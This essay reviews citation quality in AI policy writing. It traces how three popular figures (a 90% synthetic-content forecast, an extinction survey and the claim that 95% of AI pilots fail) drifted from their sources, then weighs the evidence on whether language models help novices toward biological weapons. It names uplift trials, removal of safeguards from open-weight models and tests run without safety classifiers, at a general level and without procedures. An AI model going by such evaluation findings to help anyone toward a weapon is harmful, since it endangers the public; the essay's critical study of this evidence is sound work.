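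Preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. Tran and colleagues classified each article by its status on the day of the comment, so preprints that journals accepted later still count as preprints. The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but after adjustment for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation, no type of commenter differed reliably from any other. Peer-reviewed venues later published 43.5% of the 921 distinct preprints. Earlier research found rates of up to 66% for computer science preprints, and the rate here is probably lower because many of the cited preprints were recent.

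Self-citation was common in every sector, and no difference between sectors remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work most, because an earlier study had found this among food companies responding to public health consultations. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

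Self-citation is often reasonable, since an AI company that measured how its own model behaves has few other sources to cite. But a regulator should notice when several seemingly independent comments ultimately rely on work by the same few organisations.

Tran and colleagues did not examine why commenters cited a source or whether they described it correctly, and they could not tell whether regulators used the source. They mention a study of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment to show a court that it considered the comment.

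### How one figure drifted

The same paper contains some small examples of citation drift, including two between its results and its discussion. In the results, 43.5% is the share of distinct preprints that later passed peer review, but in the discussion it becomes the share of preprint citations. These shares can differ a good deal because commenters cited some preprints many times. If the 401 preprints that were later published had averaged three citations each, they would account for 1,203 of the 1,867 citations, or 64%. According to the discussion, businesses also most often refer to their own research, but in the results, 40.3% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses stand out because 64.1% of their own works were preprints, a higher share than for any other group.

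In a third example, Tran and colleagues remark that their 41.9% is nearly identical to a finding by Suh and Byrne, which they describe as a rise in preprint citation "in AI policy documents" from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. They add that these documents are not public comments. Most readers would take "AI policy documents" to mean white papers, strategies and think-tank reports.

A companion to Suh and Byrne's paper, on the same subject and decade, counts academic papers in Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, that contain the keywords "AI" and "policy". It reports the percentage of these papers that cite at least one arXiv preprint, and it states that official policy documents and government publications are not its focus. Its pooled figures for the United States, Europe and South Korea are 3.7% for 2015 and 38.5% for 2024, and the European figures alone are 4.8% and 38.4%.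 These are close enough to Suh and Byrne's 5% and 40% to suggest that they also counted academic papers rather than policy documents, though this is an inference from the companion.

If they did, the sentence in Tran and colleagues' paper changed the subject of the claim from academic papers about AI policy to AI policy documents. The mistake is easy to make because "AI policy research" and "AI policy documents" sound alike. A later writer could then accurately cite the sentence for the claim that 40% of what governments cite on AI has not been peer reviewed.

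Even if both studies had examined the same documents, their figures would still not be directly comparable, because the 41.9% is a share of citations and the companion's figures are shares of papers. Suppose ten papers have 50 references each, and four of them each cite one preprint. Then 40% of the papers cite a preprint, but only 0.8% of the citations (4 of 500) are to preprints. When reference lists are equally long, the share of papers can never be lower than the share of citations, and it is usually much higher. To match the companion's measure, Tran and colleagues would need the percentage of comments that cite at least one preprint. Their 41.9% is close to 40% only by coincidence.

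The only direct measurements of official documents here are much lower. Furnas and colleagues found that preprints made up between 1% and 4% of the papers that only one party's committees or think tanks cited. But those documents cover every subject and end in 2021, and Overton may miss preprints that lack a DOI. The true share for recent government documents on AI could be 5% or 40%. The drifted sentence may turn out to be right, but its source doesn't establish that.

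Anyone who goes back to the companion paper should take the numbers from its tables, because the text often gives different ones.

| Region and year | Rate in the text | Rate in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | about 10.5% | 31.4% |
| Europe, 2018 | about 9.2% | 15.8% |
| South Korea, 2020 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| South Korea, 2022 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Europe, 2024 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The tables are more credible, since they include the underlying counts and the percentages follow from them. For Europe in 2024, 633 of 1,647 papers cited an arXiv preprint, or 38.4%. The text's figure of 48.1% would mean that European use of preprints kept rising after the release of ChatGPT. In the tables, it fell from 40.9% in 2023, and the rates in the United States and South Korea also fell in 2024.

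The keywords may also have matched papers that have nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, so a paper on teaching a robot arm to stack boxes could easily contain both "AI" and "policy". Computer scientists routinely cite preprints, so such papers would tend to push the rate up, and a boom in reinforcement learning could look like a change in the habits of policy scholars. Reading a random sample of a hundred matching papers would show roughly how many concern public policy.

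## What is found when well-known AI figures are traced to their source?

Citation counts show what kinds of source AI policy texts rely on, but checking whether a particular claim was passed on accurately requires tracing it back through each citation. The three figures below were chosen because writers on AI have repeated them widely and critics had already questioned each of them. They therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate in the literature, which would require a random sample of figures from AI policy documents.

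### "As much as 90 percent of online content"

In 2022 the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images and recordings made with AI). The report credits unnamed experts with the estimate that, by 2026, "as much as 90 %" of online content "may be synthetically generated". The footnote to this sentence cites Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, without a page number.

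The footnote cites a real book, but the book does not support the claim. *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic*, in the US magazine Reason, describes how its writer saw the figure in the New York Times, followed the newspaper's link to Europol, and then searched Schick's book for the number 90. The search led to Schick's interview with Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated videos for corporate clients. Riparbelli thought that synthetic video could reach "up to 90 per cent of all video content", perhaps within three to five years.

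Europol attributed one businessman's forecast to "experts" and extended it from video to all online content. It also changed the date, since the forecast of three to five years from the book's publication in August 2020 meant 2023 to 2025. Europol's readers could not tell that the forecast came from someone who sells synthetic video. The book's passage contains no data or method, so the chain's original source is one man's opinion about the future of his own market.

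Some of the drift may have started with Schick, who gave several versions of the forecast. In a February 2021 interview, *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), she said that within five to seven years it would be increasingly evident that all content was wholly or partly AI-generated. Schaefer recalled that one expert in Schick's book had put it at three to five years. Two months later, in *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she called the 90% figure a "really punchy stat", attributed it to "some experts", applied it to audiovisual content and moved the deadline to the end of the decade. In *We need to talk about data*, an undated article for accountants, she again credited "some experts" and conceded that the estimate might be ambitious. Europol's plural "experts" and its 2026 date could both have come from remarks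 like these, but its footnote cites only the book.

After 2022 most writers cited Europol. The New York Times' *As deepfakes flourish, countries struggle with response* (2023) kept "as much as" but replaced 2026 with "within a few years". Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted Europol's sentence accurately, but the headline on a repost has "will" where Europol wrote "may". EMARKETER's *Navigating the AI content boom*, a market research firm's briefing, presented the footnoted remark as the finding of "a study by Europol". Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) dropped both "as much as" and "may". In September 2026, a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) gave Europol's forecast as 92% in one paragraph and 90% in another.

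Schick and Riparbelli also changed their own accounts. In January 2023 Schick presented the forecast as her own view, according to PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023). According to her biography on the website of the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, her book predicts more than 90% by 2030. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, recalled predicting 95% of internet content by 2025. The book records a lower share, and only of video. He may have made a separate prediction elsewhere, or he may have misremembered.

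| Date | Who | Share | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Riparbelli, in Schick's book | up to 90% | all video content | three to five years |
| April 2021 | Schick, to Wiblin and Harris | up to 90% | online audiovisual content | end of the decade |
| Undated | Schick, in her article | 90% | online video | five to seven years |
| 2022 | Europol | as much as 90% | online content | 2026 |
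| January 2023 | The New York Times | as much as 90% | online content | within a few years |
| January 2023 | Schick, quoted by PetaPixel | 90% | online content | 2025 |
| 2023 | EMARKETER | as much as 90% | online information | 2026 |
| Undated | Schick's SAG-AFTRA biography | over 90% | online content | 2030 |
| October 2025 | Axios | 90% | online content | 2026 |
| October 2025 | Riparbelli | 95% | internet content | 2025 |

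The Europol and Schick versions both trace back to Riparbelli, but someone who met several of these versions might count all three as independent forecasters who roughly agree. Schick also advises Riparbelli's company, Synthesia, according to the same biography, though that does not show that she did so when she wrote the book. She named Riparbelli and his company in the book, which allowed the Reason writer to trace the claim.

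Schick defended the figure in a 2023 interview (Astorga, *Generative artificial intelligence is going to change*), explaining that she expected most online content would soon have "some layer of AI creation". She gave Instagram and TikTok filters as early examples. Synthesia's *The Future of (Synthetic) Media* (2023) uses a similarly broad definition and counts a photo of a real person as synthetic once a filter adds bunny ears. On that definition, 90% is much easier to believe and much less alarming. Europol also defined synthetic media broadly, as media that AI has generated or manipulated, and noted that most uses were harmless. But few writers who repeated the figure mentioned this, and someone reading "AI-generated" would be unlikely to think of a filtered photo.

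Riparbelli defended his figure by saying that the present share is hard to measure and will get close to it in the coming years. Researchers have measured the share for text, with results that depend heavily on what they count. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical traces of AI writing. Of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Many of the 10,000 pages are older than ChatGPT, and among those published since its release, the share was over a third.

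*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after adjusting for the detector's mistakes and for differences between the sample and the web as a whole. The study also used Open Pangram, at least for comparison, so the gap between 10% and one in four presumably comes more from the choice of pages and the adjustments than from the software.

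The highest estimate covers only new articles. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. It classified 49.9% of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated, and the share had stayed near half for five quarters. Graphite did not test how well the detectors handle AI drafts that a person has rewritten. Axios, reporting on an earlier version of the study, noted that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so the true share of human writing could be larger. People see far less of this material than its volume suggests, since Graphite found that humans had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search.

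None of these studies counted video, which was the subject of the original forecast. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* describes the nearest evidence, a test by Kapwing, which sells video tools. Kapwing opened new accounts and classified the first 500 videos that each platform recommended. It judged 59% of the TikTok videos and 21% of the YouTube Shorts to be "AI slop". Videos recommended to new users are a poor sample of all online video, so nobody can say how far Riparbelli's forecast missed.

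The popular version was wrong for text, since even half of new articles is far below 90%, and the share of all pages is lower still. Europol's own sentence is harder to refute, because "as much as 90%" is consistent with any smaller share, as the Reason writer joked. The poor sourcing was visible from the start, but only these measurements showed that the figure was also too high.

Some reports have also begun to misstate the measurements. UTS reported that about 52% of information on the internet was AI-generated and said several research companies had confirmed this. The only company it named for that number was Graphite, whose study covered newly published articles, not everything online. UTS also described Graphite's sample as news articles, although it included articles and listicles of every kind.

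### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, wrote in the New York Times that half of the more than 700 leading academics and researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a talk that month, Harris and Raskin gave a shorter version, that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI.

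The primary source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a small research group. AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. One question asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

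Only 162 people answered that question, so the "half" was about 81 people, while a reader of the newspaper article would have assumed more than 350. With a sample that small, the margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way. The 83% who did not respond are a larger source of uncertainty, because people who worry about AI might be more or less willing than others to fill in such a survey.

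The wording of the question also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, without mentioning control, the median was 5%, lower than when the question specified a loss of control. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause such a catastrophe, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. The answers therefore look more like rough impressions than calculated probabilities. Another question, which more people answered, was about the long-run effects of AI that could outperform humans. In response, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example.

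AI Impacts then ran a much larger survey, which addresses the complaint about too few respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The medians were again 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The response rate was about 15%, so the doubt about who chose to answer remains.

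The popular claim was therefore wrong about how many people it was based on, and otherwise mostly imprecise. "Half" is near the top of the range found in the larger survey. "Extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which some respondents may have had mainly in mind, and "AI researchers" should be "researchers who answered". A more accurate version would be that between two-fifths and half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction at 10% or more. This is still opinion, and researchers who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting AI's effects on humanity.

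### "95% of generative AI pilots fail"

In August 2025 the magazine Fortune reported in a headline that, according to an MIT report, 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Other news outlets, investors and consultants repeated the claim within days. The report, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally et al., 2025), came from NANDA, a project that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents and is linked to the MIT Media Lab. MIT itself had not conducted a study of corporate AI.

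Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. If these are percentages of the 52 organisations, the 5% would be two or three organisations.

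On these figures, 5 of every 20 organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, so the failure rate among them was 75%. The 95% figure is higher because it also counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the corresponding shares were 80%, 50% and 40%, so four in five of the organisations that piloted them went on to use them. A reader of the headline would have thought both kinds of tool were failing.

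The mistake in the headline began in the primary source. In their summary, Challapally and colleagues wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and also that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value. The first claim is about organisations and the second is about pilots, and neither matches the 5% of organisations with a task-specific tool in production. Somebody who checked the headline only against the summary would therefore have found support for it.

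"Failure" was also defined broadly. A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had brought a marked and sustained gain in productivity or profit. A pilot could therefore count as a failure if it saved staff some time without visibly affecting the accounts, or if it was still running. Many business projects take longer than a few months to show up in profits.

Challapally and colleagues described their figures as "directionally accurate" and acknowledged that they came from interviews, not official company reporting, and that definitions of success might differ between organisations. This is a fair defence of the looser claim that many companies had spent money on custom AI tools with little to show for it by mid-2025, but it cannot support a number as exact as 95%. They also had an interest in the conclusion, since they recommended tools that learn and remember,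 and NANDA builds infrastructure for AI agents of that kind.

The popular claim that 95% of corporate pilots fail was wrong, because the report's own percentages imply a much lower rate. People who repeated the claim also imprecisely called the source an MIT study, and left out that the sample was small and that "failure" meant no measurable gain. The true failure rate in 2025 could still have been high. The report gives a reason to suspect that it was, but too little evidence to estimate it.

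## Can a claim with weak citations still deserve action?

A writer can leave out a doubtful figure about failed AI pilots, but a government cannot ignore every doubtful warning, because waiting for good evidence of a danger may mean acting too late. One warning, often repeated since 2023, is that openly released language models raise the risk of a biological attack. Anyone can download an openly released model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, then run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, so people who believed the warning had a reason to restrict open release before any harm occurred.

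### The 2023 audit

In 2023 the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) published the policy paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. One of the dangers it listed was that models could help people make biological weapons. Later that year a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong checked every citation in the paper that concerned biological risk.

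The auditor checked whether the sources showed that a model gives people information they could not easily find on the internet or in a textbook. The auditor also checked whether they showed that a lack of information stops attackers, rather than a lack of equipment, materials or practical skill. If the internet is just as good, or if information is a minor obstacle, an open model adds little danger.

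Some of the citations were to background material that addressed neither question. One paper described an AI agent for chemistry that relied on 17 tools designed by human experts. Other citations led to AI companies. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 described what the model could do with information that was already public. Anthropic had written in a blog post that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with internet access alone. The company thought the effect was small at the time but likely to become large within two or three years. It did not publish the tests. The policy paper also cited a newspaper report of congressional testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the same judgement.

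The remaining citations led back to one experiment, a 2023 classroom exercise by Emily Soice and colleagues. The policy paper cited it directly, and so did one of the paper's sources, a statement from a biosecurity meeting. An overview of AI and biological misuse also cited the exercise, but called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether models would add anything to what was already on the internet. According to Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. Soice and colleagues took the results to suggest that chatbots would make dangerous agents "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training.

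No group attempted the task with only the internet, so the exercise showed that chatbots can pass on information but could not show that they make it easier to get. The number of footnotes in the policy paper made the literature look broad, but the citation chains led back to evidence from about ten students and one company's own claims.

The auditor also examined a follow-up by some of the same researchers, several of them from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Participants with more training in biology questioned Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, and a version without its safeguards. This study also had no internet-only group. The paper's conclusion was about future models, so the auditor asked why it needed an experiment on a current one. The auditor argued that if search engines had been invented only in 2020, a similar experiment would have shown that they too help people find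 dangerous information, and that few readers would have wanted to ban them.

### The replies

An author of the follow-up experiment agreed on the forum that an internet-only group would have made the work much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also conceded that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model is more valuable as a cheap expert tutor than as a store of facts. The author suggested that anyone confident that models would not help attackers should also be willing to bet that models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research in the next three to ten years.

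This is a good argument, and it needs no experiment. The auditor replied that a tutor helps mostly by answering innocent questions. Models that run on a company's own servers would answer those too, so restricting open models would not remove the help.

Other commenters thought the audit had misread the policy paper. They pointed to a footnote stating that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. The paper recommended that developers assess a model's risks and withhold it if they outweighed the benefits, which is less restrictive than a ban. The auditor accepted part of this criticism but maintained that the paper's factual claims were about models at some indefinite future time, while its recommendations were about the present.

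A SecureBio employee raised the harder problem that some of the evidence may be too dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that if someone misreads a secret example, outsiders cannot correct the mistake. The auditor replied that organisations seeking laws on the basis of secret information owe the public unusually careful reasoning, and should pay critics they trust to examine it.

The auditor had also pointed out that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported both GovAI and many of the people whose work GovAI cited, and suggested that the funder might have got the conclusions it wanted. Commenters who had experience with the funder said that it gives grantees a lot of freedom. One commenter cited research with the same funding that reached the opposite conclusion, that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. Shared funding is a reason to check a group of papers carefully,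 but the missing control group was a defect regardless of who funded the work.

### The first controlled studies

Researchers soon ran the missing comparison, measuring "uplift", or how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. At RAND, Christopher Mouton and colleagues assigned 15 teams, 45 people in all, to plan a hypothetical attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Plans from the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them with biology doctorates, and also found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving full statistics.

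Peppin and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk lacked scientific support, given the models of the time. They also stressed that getting information is only an early step, and that nobody had studied how help with that step changes the chance of completing the later steps.

Their review also has weaknesses. According to the caption of its table of studies, every study that made a comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase, but the table marks the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The contractor Gryphon Scientific worked on three of the four studies, so they are not fully independent. Some of the review's authors worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models and could be hurt by restrictions on them.

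A non-significant result is also easy to overstate. With fifteen teams, the RAND study could detect only a very large difference, so its result doesn't rule out a modest effect. "No statistically significant uplift" can become "no uplift" as easily as "may" became "will" in the headlines about Europol's forecast.

### What the later evidence shows

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on the last day of 2025. They held dialogues with three models from 2024, including the openly released Llama 3.1, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a task relevant to weapons. They also argued that earlier assessments had put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and struggle to write down. Their summary describes no comparison with the internet,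 and dialogues that researchers conduct themselves cannot show how a novice would fare. The evidence is the same kind as that from the 2023 exercise, though the models are much better.

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* appears to cite the paper for the statement that "current frontier models" can guide a user through the task, though the models in the paper were about two years old by then. The statement may well be true of 2026 models, but dialogues with their predecessors do not establish it.

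The most direct test of novices took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the judges did not know who had used a model.

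Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few succeeded that the results are compatible with models making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. But people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

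The effect is large on computer-based work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology problems that also require software skills, found that leading models match or exceed experts.

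*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reason to doubt that hands-on skill was the obstacle, which is a natural explanation for the gap between the laboratory and the computer. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with models as passing an early planning step that they could do entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had a workable plan when they went into the laboratory. The others' plans could not have worked, often because a model had given wrong advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding.

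Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. That makes a larger effect more likely in a future trial, but better advice may not lead more novices to succeed, and the reanalysis did not test novices with the newer models. SecureBio also had a stake in the question, since its staff had defended the claim about future models in 2023.

Companies have also run their own trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes Amazon's test of an unnamed model before release. In it, 527 participants planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved a model. In biology, the experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's,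 but the plans did not improve enough to count as "material uplift". That demanding threshold required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met it, and they no longer did after Amazon added safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues are less careful with other people's studies. They describe the RAND experiment by Mouton and colleagues twice in a row as if it were two studies, citing the same report both times. They also write that OpenAI's evaluation had no control group, although Peppin and colleagues list it as a comparison with internet access. Their bibliography gives the wrong first author for the trials by Hong and Zhang. These mistakes don't affect Amazon's own measurements, but anyone who relied on the paper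 for a summary of the field would repeat them.

| Study | Models tested | Compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 and other chatbots | nothing | planning | possible uplift |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | models of summer 2023 | internet | planning | no significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | internet | planning | no significant uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | leading models of mid-2025 | internet | laboratory work | no significant uplift, some signs of benefit |
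| Zhang | several | internet | computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | unnamed pre-release model | internet | planning | below the threshold in biology |

The evidence has come to support the warning more strongly, though unevenly. Models now clearly help novices with biological problems on a computer. Nobody has shown that they help novices complete the physical work, and the only large trial of that used models more than a year old. Most of the evidence is also about models that companies run on their own servers, so it applies to open release only if openly released models are about as capable.

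### Does that vindicate the original citations?

The later evidence does not make the 2023 citations better. Students with chatbots would have collected alarming information whether or not a search engine would have worked just as well, so the exercise had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have barely changed readers' confidence in the claim.

If a trial of 2026 models found a large effect in the laboratory, the people who gave the warning would have been right, but the exercise would still have provided no evidence for it. A writer who wants to make the case today should cite the trial by Zhang, which found an effect and could have found none. By the same reasoning, the early null results were reasonable evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024, but they did not refute a warning about future models.

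### Evidence that only a company has seen

The auditor thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence the policy paper cited. They were still weak support, because readers could not learn how many people took part, what the comparison was, or how small the "small" effect was. None of those details would help an attacker, so Anthropic could have published them and still kept methods of attack secret. Hong and colleagues published the equivalent details for their trial.

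Companies have other reasons to be vague. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies not to put known dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. The researchers also argue that voluntary disclosure can mislead by revealing only what makes a company look good. In this case the disclosure was alarming, but a warning about open models can also suit a company that keeps its own models closed.

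Since then, companies have begun to report on real use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes one such announcement. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that the announcement covered five cases and that Anthropic blocked the users although no law required it to. Real cases can show who tries to misuse a model, which staged experiments cannot. But outsiders cannot tell how many cases the company missed, or whether it judged these five correctly. The users were also scientists, so the cases provide little evidence about whether models help novices.

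Outside researchers with better access can check some of this. Hong and colleagues ran the models without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests, so filters that a determined user might evade did not distort the results. This also makes their trial more like using an open model whose safeguards somebody has removed. Rodriguez and colleagues could do their reanalysis because they could read the transcripts. Specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights helped write Amazon's study, but Amazon has not named the model and changed its training after the test, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

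A company may choose its outside evaluators and limit what they publish, so their involvement does not by itself make a result trustworthy. In July 2025, twenty AI policy researchers proposed in *Science* that developers and evaluators disclose the conditions of each test, including whether the developer paid the evaluators, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavourable findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts, suggests publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Officials could then examine the details behind a statement like Anthropic's, and the public could at least see how the company had reached it.

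### How much evidence should come first?

The argument over biological risk is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. The *Science* researchers want policy that is guided by evidence and also generates more of it. They emphasise marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and they place biological attacks among the risks with partial but possibly growing evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to share safety information, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They would also strengthen defences outside AI, such as those among suppliers of biological materials, because these reduce the danger with or without AI.

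Casper and colleagues worry that calls for evidence become a reason to do nothing. If a rule must wait for evidence, and the companies it would bind hold most of that evidence, they can delay the rule by not sharing what they have. Casper and colleagues point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which stressed scientific uncertainty for years to put off regulation. The *Science* researchers mention the same history.

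Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on an ingredient in food. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

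They consider the objection that process rules burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. They reply that large developers have already promised to do much of what these rules require, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, democracy is working as it should. The first point is less convincing for a small group that releases open models, which may have made no such promises and may have no staff to write the reports.

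The two groups would probably agree about most things on biological risk. Casper and two of the *Science* researchers co-authored the review by Peppin and colleagues, which recommended better threat models and tests before governments mandate any particular assessment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to read a demand for more evidence as ordinary caution or a delaying tactic.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, are more concerned about the quality of the evidence than the timing of the rules. They want AI researchers to register their hypotheses before running experiments, use larger samples and publish negative results, and want policymakers to demand this. Their cautionary example is a 2010 economics paper on public debt and growth, which governments used to defend spending cuts before other researchers found errors in its calculations. They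 also note an argument that the 2010 paper supported a European treaty limiting debt to 60% of national income, but this part of the example is weak because the European Union had adopted that limit in the 1990s.

The trial by Hong and colleagues met most of the higher standards proposed for such studies. It was registered in advance, reported a null result and was the largest public trial of its kind, but it had too few successes to settle the question. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, which is slow for the industry. One expert at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting complained that studies shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Higher standards would make such studies more reliable, but would also delay some of them.

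### What would have been justified in 2023?

Suppose a minister in late 2023 had the policy paper, the audit and the replies to it. An honest summary would have been that nobody had measured whether language models helped attackers more than the internet did, that models were improving quickly, and that one company reported a small effect it expected to grow. The right response to this ignorance depends on how burdensome each possible measure would be.

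*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a later GovAI paper, makes a rough estimate of the danger using an explicit model, which the 2023 policy paper lacked. The model multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus by the share who would try, the share who would evade the authorities and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped them with planning, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He equates this increase to about 12,000 additional expected deaths, or $100 billion, a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

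These numbers rest heavily on judgement, and Righetti's own range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. They are still good enough to compare measures of very different cost. If a $20 million programme of controlled trials let a government prevent a tenth of that harm for one year, the benefit would be $10 billion. The programme would be worth paying for if the chance that models would soon reach Righetti's threshold were above 0.2%, or above 2% if he has overestimated the harm tenfold. In 2023 a reasonable person could easily have believed that the chance was above either figure, even without the evidence from the students' use of chatbots.

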